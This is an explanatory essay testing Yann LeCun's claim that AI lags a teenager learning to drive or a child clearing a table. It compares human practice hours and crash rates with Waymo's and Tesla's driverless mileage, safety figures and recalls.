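# Comparing AI with human and animal physical skill: household chores and learning to drive

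## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs pass bar exams and win mathematics olympiads, but machines that drive, walk or handle objects have improved more slowly. Researchers often judge these machines by comparing them with people and animals, such as a teenager learning to drive, a child clearing the dinner table or a cat working out how to reach a shelf. Some argue that if a machine needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive, or cannot do a chore that a child does when first asked, then AI is still a long way from human-level intelligence, however well it writes or calculates.

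The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was chief AI scientist at Meta for years. He did much of the founding work on convolutional neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition.

### Versions of the argument

LeCun's numbers have varied slightly. An early version appears at the start of O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, an interview in the book *Architects of Intelligence*. He says a person learns to drive in 15 hours "without crashing into anything", while a car using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) has to go off a cliff 10,000 times before it learns not to.

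By February 2022 the human figure had risen from 15 hours to 20. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a company post that previewed a position paper by LeCun, compares a teenager who has never driven with the best driving systems of the day. Those systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, and they still drove less reliably than people. The position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, came out later that year. Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the paper's ideas, again gives the human figure as "twenty hours or so". LeCun's *Learning From Observation* puts the machine figure at hundreds of thousands of hours for programs that imitate human drivers and millions of hours for reinforcement learning.

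By 2024 the argument included other examples besides the young driver. The slides that LeCun (2024) showed at the University of Washington in January list three feats: any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table "in one shot", and any house cat can plan complex actions. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a Harvard lecture of 28 March, has the same list, but on a later slide the child learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher "in minutes". Doing a task on the first try is different from learning it in minutes, and a robot might manage either without the other.

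That same month Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, forecast that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. LeCun replied "No." and said that if Musk were right, there would be AI systems "that could teach themselves to drive a car in 20 hours of practice". He added that fully autonomous, reliable self-driving cars still did not exist. VCPost's *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'* (2024) and Business Today's *Godfather of AI shuts down Elon Musk* (2024) both quote his reply.

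He made the same case in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he asks why there are systems that pass the bar exam but no domestic robots. He also says that training a program to imitate human drivers, using the millions of hours of recordings available, "doesn't actually quite work" because the result is not reliable enough.

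The shortest version of the argument is a post on X of 4 July 2026, which LeCun wrote in a dispute with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson about the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). LeCun (2026) wrote that there are still no "level-5" self-driving cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere a person could, and certainly none that learn "in a few hours of practice like any teenager". He added that no household robot can match a ten-year-old "the first time we ask", and that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. The argument relies heavily on the number of practice hours, which earlier versions gave as twenty rather than "a few".

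### Three claims

The July post contains three separate complaints. The first, that no car can drive everywhere, is about final performance, which is how well a system does a task once its training is over, however long the training took. The second, that no car learns to drive in a few hours, is about learning speed, which is how little practice or data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers also call this sample efficiency. The third uses the example of a ten-year-old who does a chore the first time anyone asks. This is first-attempt success, which researchers call "zero-shot" performance. It means doing a task, or doing it in a new place, without any training on that task or in that place.

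A system can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Dawid and LeCun themselves noted in 2023 that Cruise, Waymo and Baidu were already running driverless taxis in parts of San Francisco, Phoenix and Beijing. The cars' final performance was good enough to go without a driver in those areas, but they had learned far more slowly than a teenager does.

The reverse happens too. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) cites a 2007 paper by Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp titled "Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes". Any teenager would need longer than that, but a short training time means little unless one knows what the learner could do at the end of it. A program could learn to steer along an empty road in 20 minutes and still be unable to handle a junction, a cyclist or heavy rain.

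First-attempt success is different from both. A robot that walks into a kitchen it has never seen and puts the plates in the dishwasher has succeeded at the first attempt there, even if its makers spent years collecting the data behind it, and even if it breaks one plate in five. A second robot might load one particular dishwasher perfectly but fail in the house next door. It has excellent final performance on its one task but no first-attempt success anywhere else.

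LeCun judges intelligence by learning speed more than by final performance. He told the audience in India that intelligence "is not just a collection of skills" but the ability to learn new skills very quickly, and even to accomplish new tasks without training for them. By that standard, a flawless driverless car would be weak evidence of intelligence if it took a billion miles to train. His reply to Musk mixes the two measures. He says that if machines were that smart, they would learn to drive in 20 hours, which is a claim about learning speed, but the evidence he adds, the lack of reliable self-driving cars, is about final performance. If a company produced a reliable car after an enormous training run, he would lose that evidence, but his claim about learning speed would be unaffected.

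Other people use the driving example without comparing how long learning takes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive a car at least as well as a person, and he points to the long timetables that even the leaders of self-driving companies give. His version concerns only final performance, so good enough driverless cars would be enough to answer his argument but not LeCun's.

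### Policies, demonstrations and levels of automation

A policy is the program that drives the car or moves the robot's arm. It takes in sensor readings, such as camera images or the positions of the robot's joints, and chooses the next action, many times over. One common way to train a policy is by imitation. A person does the task while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. This recording is called a demonstration, and the policy learns from it to produce the person's action when it gets similar input. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions itself and adjusts according to a reward. This is easy in a video game, where thousands of copies can play at once, but on the road every trial takes time and, as Dawid and LeCun point out, can kill somebody.

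The number of hours it takes to learn a skill depends on when the count starts. A seventeen-year-old learning to drive has already spent years walking around obstacles, judging the speed of approaching cars and watching adults drive. Prior experience is everything a learner brings to a task from earlier life, earlier training or evolution. LeCun takes it into account, and in his Harvard slides he puts a child's waking hours by the age of four at 16,000. By his account, the twenty hours in the car are the last and smallest part of the learning.

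Engineers grade self-driving cars on a scale that ends at level 5, and the top two levels matter most for the argument. A level-4 car drives without a human driver, but only within set areas and conditions. Shane (2019), in *Many of us thought we'd be riding in AI-driven cars by now*, gives controlled routes as an example of this compromise. A level-5 car would drive wherever a person could. Dawid and LeCun describe it as reliable in any environment without human attention, so it needs no steering wheel or pedals.

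The driverless taxis of 2023 were level 4. LeCun's remark in India that "we don't even have self-driving cars" was true only if "self-driving" means level 5. Level 5 is a strict standard for comparison with a learner, because few people can drive reliably in every environment, and hardly any can after twenty hours of practice.

### Moravec's paradox

The Harvard slide with the dishwasher, the teenager and the cat ends with the statement "We keep bumping into Moravec's paradox" and the explanation that things easy for humans are difficult for AI "and vice versa". Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, made a somewhat narrower comparison in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception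 and mobility.

He had in mind machines from the early 1970s, which he describes in *The Universal Robot*. Research groups at MIT and Stanford had attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best programs for controlling the arms performed far worse than a six-month-old child, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failing completely.

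Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Rickard's *Moravec's Paradox* summarizes it as the claim that high-level reasoning developed recently, on top of much older sensory and motor skills. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* adds that natural selection works very slowly, so only old skills have had time to become highly optimized. Human sight and grasping are therefore harder for engineers to match than human chess, which relies on newer, less optimized abilities.

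Arithmetic is the extreme case. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* observes that computers do sums with as few switching operations as possible, whereas people find calculation laborious. Serious analysis of a single image, by contrast, took early machines hours, while human eyes and brains did something far more elaborate many times a second. People may often call a task hard because their own brains and bodies are poorly suited to it.

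LeCun gives another reason, which does not depend on evolution. He said in India that language is a sequence of discrete symbols from a finite set, so it is fairly easy to train a system to predict the next word. Signals from the physical world are continuous, noisy and high-dimensional (a single camera frame holds millions of numbers). The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations. More computing power might be enough if the difficulty comes from evolution's long head start, and Moravec did predict in 1976 that machine perception would start to improve once computers were fast enough. But faster machines with the same training methods may not be enough if the difficulty comes from the kind of signal.

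The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions whether there is anything to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), he objects that nobody has tested the paradox empirically. He thinks it reflects what AI researchers find worthwhile to work on, and that it cannot predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI.

His point about what researchers choose to work on is about selection bias. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as putting ten names in alphabetical order, and many are hard for both, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead. Nobody writes papers calling these ironic. If only the surprising cases get attention, difficulty for people and difficulty for computers will seem inversely related, even if they aren't across tasks in general. The blog post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*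 attributes the same impression to memory, because people judge by the examples that come to mind.

One reader replied under Narayanan's essay that he was overthinking the claim and that it was never meant to be exhaustive. In the reader's view, it only notes the irony that chess and calculation, which people consider hard, are trivial for a simple computer, while trivial household tasks are not. This seems right about Moravec, who was comparing board games and test questions with the skills of infants. It is a weaker defense of LeCun's slide, where "and vice versa" turns the observation into a law, which is what Narayanan attacks. Epoch AI defends a version of the paradox, but not this law. It notes that even mid-sized language models do many things no human can, such as reading 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answering questions on them.

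LeCun's argument does not need Moravec's paradox as a general law. We can find out whether a car can learn to drive in twenty hours, or whether a robot can load a dishwasher, by observing cars and robots. The paradox also can't be used to predict how long a gap between AI and human or animal skill will last.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun thinks machines fall short because they lack world models. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including what will follow from an action, so a person or machine can use it to plan. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on driving, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 work on the mental models through which people understand their surroundings.

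In the design that Meta AI published, the world model fills in what the senses miss, as when a driver hears metal crunch nearby and knows there has been an accident without seeing the cars. It also predicts several plausible futures, so a driver slows down before a junction in case another car runs the stop sign. The post's best example is a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery and that hard driving will end in a skid, and so can take care the first time.

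Such a model would reduce the amount of practice needed. Dawid and LeCun write that people imagine most outcomes instead of trying them all. Someone who can picture a car going over a cliff, for example, does not need to drive it over to learn to avoid doing so. LeCun wants machines to acquire this knowledge much as babies do, mostly by watching, but from video. Experiments are needed to determine whether world models make learning as quick as he expects.

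LeCun has staked the latest part of his career on this argument. When he spoke at the RAISE Summit in 2026, he had left Meta seven months earlier to co-found AMI Labs, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a name he had already preferred to AGI at Meta because human intelligence is "quite specialized", as he says in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts the bet at a billion dollars.

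## What a teenager can do after twenty hours of driving practice

Most new drivers practise for far more than twenty hours before passing their test. British law sets no minimum, so the figures there reflect how much practice learners choose to do. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers* (2026) cites several studies of people who had passed. The averages range from 37 to 52 hours with an instructor, plus 13 to 20 hours with family or friends, for a total of 50 to 72 hours. These are drivers' own estimates and exclude people who gave up, and the department thinks individuals probably varied a lot. Some seventeen-year-olds may well pass after twenty hours, but LeCun's claim is about any seventeen-year-old.

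The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the British driving test, used to publish its own average. The insurer Collingwood's guide *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need* gives it as 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice. The agency withdrew the figure because the government was consulting on a legal minimum, according to DVSA's *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period* (2026). Even with this much practice, many learners fail. The insurer Howden's page *How many driving lessons do I need?* gives a pass rate of 55.8% for 17-year-olds and about 48% nationally.

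Every US state except Arkansas and Mississippi requires learners to drive a set number of hours with a parent or another experienced driver, on top of any professional lessons, according to *Summary of State Laws Addressing the Supervised Driving Requirement* (Gammer, Feeley and colleagues, 2025). Most states ask for 40 or 50 hours, and Maine asks for 70. Oregon asks for 100 from anyone who skips driver education. Iowa is among the few places where 20 hours is enough for a first, restricted license, and drivers there need ten more for a full one. Texas used to require 20 but raised its minimum to 30, according to *Strong graduated licensing laws maximize benefits*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

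We can't tell from legal minimums how much teenagers practice. Parents usually sign off the hours, and in one survey that Gammer and colleagues cite, only 15% of Minnesota parents knew how many hours their state required. Still, twenty hours is low by either country's figures.

### Skills that take hours and skills that take years

*Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016), a review of research on novice drivers, estimates that learners need about six hours to gain basic control of the car. By then most can steer, hold a lane, turn, reverse, and speed up and stop smoothly. The estimate comes from one of the few studies on the question, but it fits the experience of instructors and parents. A teenager with twenty hours of practice has therefore also had time to drive in traffic.

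Basic control is only a small part of what a driver needs. The British syllabus in DVSA's *Driving skills* (2026) lists 27 skills in eight groups, including observation and planning, junctions, road types, driving conditions and driving independently. The harder skills involve other people. A driver joining a motorway has to judge how fast the cars behind are going and whether one of them will make room. Simons-Morton and Ehsani say nobody knows how much practice such skills take. One reason is that the supervisor picks easy roads and steps in early, which hides what the learner can't yet do.

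Researchers have studied one of these skills, hazard perception, more closely than most. It means recognizing a dangerous situation before it develops, such as a child on the pavement who may run into the street. *Personality Traits and Beliefs About Peers' On-Road Behaviors* describes three experiments in which drivers looked for hazards in video clips of roads, and experienced drivers did better than novices in all three. *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial of better parental teaching, cites research that attributes more than 45% of novices' crashes to failing to anticipate and respond to a hazard. A 2008 British study found that training can improve hazard perception, but parents mostly teach their children to handle the car and find the way.

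Novice drivers struggle partly because they still have to think about steering, which leaves them little attention for watching the pavement. Psychologists divide the learning of a complex skill into three overlapping stages: knowing what to do, learning to apply it in varied conditions, and finally doing it without conscious thought.

Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe a test-track experiment in which drivers had to use a phone as they approached a traffic light. New teenage drivers were more likely than experienced adults to run the red light, though they were better at the phone task. After a year and an average of 3,000 miles of driving on their own, they had not improved at stopping for the light.

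Other mistakes come from following the rules too literally. In a study covered by the same review, Pradhan and colleagues watched video of 42 novices and their parents driving the same cars through the same junctions and merges. At first the teenagers checked their mirrors and signaled more often than the adults did. The adults tended to signal when another vehicle was present, and over the first year the teenagers came to do the same.

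### Crash rates after the test

Tefft compared American drivers by age in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). He divided the crashes in government records for 2014 and 2015 by mileage from a national survey of drivers. The rates count every driver in a crash, regardless of fault. They convert to the following average distances driven per crash.

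| Driver's age | Miles per police-reported crash | Miles per crash with injuries | Miles per fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 70,000 | 277,000 | 27 million |
| 18–19 | 137,000 | 508,000 | 40 million |
| 20–24 | 175,000 | 637,000 | 47 million |
| 25–29 | 190,000 | 667,000 | 50 million |
| 30–39 | 305,000 | 1.1 million | 83 million |
| 60–69 | 415,000 | 1.5 million | 96 million |

The youngest drivers crash more than four times as often per mile as people in their thirties, but their crashes are still infrequent. They drive about 70,000 miles per police-reported crash, which is more than 2,300 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour.

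Newer data show a similar pattern. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports 7.5 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles for drivers aged 16 to 19 in 2022, and 1.9 for those aged 30 to 59. In Britain, according to the Department for Transport, 127 drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured per billion miles in 2024, compared with 39 at ages 30 to 35 and 24 at ages 56 to 60.

Some of this difference has nothing to do with practice. Teenagers take more risks than adults, and a teenage passenger doubles a novice's risk of a fatal crash. A computer isn't subject to peer pressure, so only part of the gap reflects how long driving takes to learn. But Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that novices of every age drive worst when they start and improve with experience, although those who start older have less to improve.

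New drivers improve fastest at the beginning. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, followed newly qualified drivers through those months, when crash risk is already falling. They found changes in skill, but also in thrill-seeking and in how people felt about their status as drivers. According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, drivers learn fastest in the first six months and 1,000 miles of driving alone, then improve more slowly over the following years. According to *HazAPP*, teenagers' crashes fall by a total of 40% after 18 months.

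Teenagers vary widely around the average. Guo and colleagues, in another analysis that Simons-Morton and Ehsani review, recorded the crashes and near-crashes of 42 novices over their first 18 months with a license. About a third had few or none. Another third had many for about six months, then improved rapidly until they were nearly as safe as the first group. The remaining third had many throughout and didn't improve. With only 42 drivers these proportions are rough, but they suggest that no single figure can describe how long a teenager takes to learn. Across the first 18 months, teenagers' risk of a crash or near-crash was almost four times that of adults, according to a study summarized in *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*.

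The evidence is mixed on whether more hours of practice before the test would prevent many of these crashes. Gammer and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which learners who averaged 117 supervised hours had 40% fewer crashes in their first two years, but they also cite a 2015 analysis of American licensing laws that found no benefit from requiring more hours. IIHS's *Graduated licensing calculator*, by contrast, assumes that more required practice reduces insurance claims. Weak enforcement could explain some of the disappointing results. An hour of driving beside a parent may also teach less about driving alone than an hour alone does.

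### What the learner gets besides practice

Learner drivers rarely crash while someone is supervising them, but their crash rate jumps when they start driving alone. LeCun's early remark that people learn in 15 hours "without crashing into anything" fits the supervised period, when the learner isn't the only one preventing crashes. Simons-Morton and Ehsani call the supervisor's role "co-driving". Supervisors give directions, tell the learner to slow down before a turn, point out a crossing where a pedestrian may appear, and forbid phone use. In a driving-school car, the instructor usually has a brake pedal too.

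Teenagers also learn from what the supervisor says. One parent in the recordings that Simons-Morton and Ehsani discuss explained that you have to drive slowly in neighborhoods because children and pets can run out from between parked cars. A learner who understands this can apply it on every residential street without ever having a near miss. A program that learns by trial and error gets only a score, and one that learns by imitation gets examples of drivers slowing down without the reason. Few parents gave explanations like this, and most of what they said was about the road directly ahead.

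Learners also get a written code, the Highway Code. DVSA recommends studying it before the first lesson, so that learners don't have to work out from examples what a sign means or who goes first at a junction. In DVSA's surveys, learners who had taken no lessons before their theory test were 25% more likely to fail their first driving test. The respondents were volunteers, and people who book lessons early may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that taking lessons before the theory test helps.

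Roads are also designed for human drivers. Engineers choose the size of signs and the length of clear view before a bend to suit ordinary people's eyesight and reaction time. Brake lights and indicators show human drivers what the car in front is about to do. Ethan Miller, commenting in an online discussion of why people learn faster than machines, argued that this design accounts for part of the human advantage. He pointed out that a blind person can't realistically learn to drive safely on today's roads, and that an immigrant who speaks no English can't pass the British theory test without first learning English or Welsh. Both are held back because the system requires abilities they lack, not because they learn slowly.

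Human-centered design explains why nearly every adult can learn to drive, but it can't explain the whole difference between tens of hours and hundreds of thousands. A self-driving car uses the same roads, and if it has cameras it can see the same signs and brake lights.

A driving test takes less than an hour, and the examiner can't check what the candidate would do if a mattress fell off a lorry. The test works because the examiner can assume that anyone who handles ordinary traffic well also knows what a mattress is and that it's better not to hit one. People learn this in the sixteen or more years before their first lesson, but a program could pass the same test without knowing it.

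### Choosing a benchmark

A teenager needs about six hours of practice to gain basic control of a car, so LeCun's twenty hours is more than enough for that. Passing the British test takes 50 to 72 hours. Finishing the steepest part of the learning curve takes another 1,000 miles of driving alone, or about 33 hours at 30 miles an hour.

Driving as safely as an experienced adult takes much longer. In Tefft's data, drivers in their thirties had lower crash rates than drivers in their late twenties, even though many Americans in their late twenties have been driving for more than ten years. Someone who drove only 3,000 miles a year, like the teenagers in the test-track study, would spend about 1,000 hours driving in ten years. This is a rough estimate of the practice needed, since part of the drop in crash rates comes from growing older, but it is fifty times LeCun's twenty hours.

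LeCun compares a teenager who has practiced driving for twenty hours with a machine that must drive reliably with nobody at the wheel. Carmakers are right to demand that reliability, but teenagers don't have it after twenty hours, and in most American states they couldn't yet legally drive alone.

Newly licensed drivers are the fairer benchmark for a claim about learning speed. A machine should match their crash record as well as pass the driving test, because the test alone is too easy to pass without understanding. American sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds have about one police-reported crash per 70,000 miles. Experienced adults are the right standard for final performance, so the crash rates of driverless taxis should be compared with theirs.

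Correcting the human figure narrows the gap but does not close it. LeCun's range for programs that imitate drivers starts at 100,000 hours. That is 5,000 times the practice of a learner with twenty hours, roughly 1,400 to 2,000 times what a British learner has had by the time they pass the test, and 100 times the 1,000 hours of an experienced adult.

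## Driverless taxis and the data behind them

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By November 2026, its cars carried passengers in 15 metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

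Waymo's driverless taxi service reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, double the number in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars drove more than a third of the 271.3 million miles in the first six months of 2026.

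Tesla sells cars with driver-assistance software that the owner must supervise, and it runs a version of the same software in its own taxis. In September 2026, Tesla said these taxis had driven over a million miles without a safety monitor aboard, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with Tesla taxi rides without a monitor, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026).

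Neither company's taxis can go everywhere. Waymo's stay within set service areas and have carried no passengers on freeways since mid-November. Tesla's newest taxi, the two-seat Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) lists only two cities where the public can ride in one, so it is also a level-4 car rather than level 5.

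### How the cars work

A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this mixture indispensable. A learner has to judge distances by eye, whereas lidar measures them, even in the dark. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so their sensing is closer to a human driver's.

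Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps of lanes, curbs and traffic signals. Each car compares its map with what its sensors detect, so it has the layout of a junction before it arrives. A teenager on an unfamiliar street has to work out the layout by looking.

Neural networks then identify the other road users and predict several paths that each might take, and the car uses these predictions to choose its own path. Human learners can already make such predictions after years of watching people. In *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), an episode of the podcast Training Data, Waymo's co-chief executive describes one large model behind three programs: the driver, a simulator, and a critic that judges the driving. The simulator does part of what LeCun wants from a world model, because it predicts how a scene will develop.

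Waymo and Tesla disagree about how much of the driving to entrust to one network. Tesla trains a network "end to end", from camera images to steering and braking. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that relying on a single such system is risky because even the best AI models still make things up, and a car on the road can't start again. Waymo has also called turning driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* describes this as an attack on Tesla. Waymo is not a neutral judge because it competes with Tesla, which now runs some taxis without monitors, though over far fewer miles than Waymo.

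Simulation lets the cars practice events that are rare or dangerous on real roads. Engineers recreate a recorded encounter and then vary it, for example by making a cyclist arrive a second earlier or a car cut in more sharply. Waymo (2018) calls this technique "fuzzing". A person learning to drive does something similar, without an engineer's help, by imagining what could go wrong.

When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can send a request for help to remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a path. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes. The staff fill some of the role of the parent in the passenger seat, but they can't brake in an emergency.

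*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from the state's regulator to show that Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026 and stopped for remote help 161,824 times. That is about one stop every 200 miles, a distance an ordinary American driver covers in less than a week.

### Safety compared with human drivers

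Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the company's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles, counts crashes regardless of fault, and divides them into eleven types. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the same group's earlier paper, on 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

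Waymo publishes newer results on its website using the same method, but the updates are not individually peer-reviewed. The figures below cover all 271.3 million miles. For the two overall results, the counts shown are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo gives.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
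| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With an injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crashes where one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These counts are large enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the overall reduction in injury crashes. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. For serious crashes it is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only three. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, possibly because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

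The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the neighborhoods where the taxis drive most. They also raise the human injury figure because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report all of its own to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

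The size of the reduction therefore depends a good deal on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark rates for human drivers are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because the human rates differ. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes would lower the overall reduction from 82% to roughly 74%, which is still large.

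Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, including teenagers and drunks, but an experienced, sober adult is the better standard for final performance. Age makes some difference, but in Tefft's national data, drivers in their sixties had only about a quarter fewer injury crashes per mile than those in their thirties. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars don't explain the result either.

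Safety advocates object that Waymo's cars are often empty and so carry fewer people who could be hurt, as *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports. By Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, as did injury crashes, so empty seats can't account for much of the improvement.

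The same group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, points out that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023. This matters little for comparing injuries, which depends on how many crashes there were to count, but it is a serious problem for comparing deaths. Drivers in their thirties average 83 million miles per fatal crash in Tefft's data, so we would expect them to have about three fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo's three serious crashes could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones, so nobody can yet tell from these numbers whether its cars kill fewer people than experienced adults do.

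### Recalls and investigations

Waymo has recalled its cars repeatedly since the start of 2025, but a recall doesn't always take cars off the road. Waymo had already fixed the fault behind its May 2025 recall with a wireless update, and the law still required a formal notice, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
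|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flooded roads |
| June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Entering freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals |

The school-bus fault has been hard to fix. The Austin school district listed 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo updated its software in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A teenager can learn the school-bus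 rule from one sentence in a handbook, and people who break it usually know it.

Freeway construction zones have caused similar trouble. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, changed its software and resumed at the end of July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in other states too, and at the end of November it still had no remedy.

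None of the closed-lane incidents injured anyone, so they don't affect Waymo's injury figures. They also happened on freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out. The crash statistics can therefore be accurate for ordinary streets without showing how the cars behave in a scene most drivers would understand at a glance.

Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had minor injuries, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, the Los Angeles Times reports, and another into Tesla's self-driving software after 58 incident reports, according to BGR.

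### Miles driven and miles learned from

Driving Waymo's 271.3 million miles at 30 miles an hour would take about nine million hours, or just over a thousand years without a break. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* puts one person's lifetime of driving at 850,000 miles, so Waymo's total is about 320 lifetimes. If each lifetime includes sixty years of driving, one person driving a normal amount each year would need about 19,000 years to cover the same distance.

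Waymo has driven even more miles in simulation, almost 7 billion by October 2018, when it was adding 10 million a day. A later summary, *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, gives a total of more than 20 billion, or about a hundred simulated miles for each driverless mile at the time. Tesla has far fewer driverless miles than Waymo but far more recorded driving to draw on, because its customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software.

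Dividing any of these totals by a teenager's twenty hours wouldn't measure learning speed. A taxi runs a finished policy and doesn't learn as it drives. Most of its miles are uneventful, so engineers have little reason to train on them all. Many of Waymo's miles also came after the cars were good enough to carry passengers, so they are better evidence of final performance than of practice.

The counts leave out a lot of training as well. Waymo's driverless miles exclude its years of testing with a person at the wheel. Engineers can also train on one recorded minute many times, or turn it into hundreds of simulated variations. Tesla's customers drive enormous distances, but the company can keep only the unusual moments.

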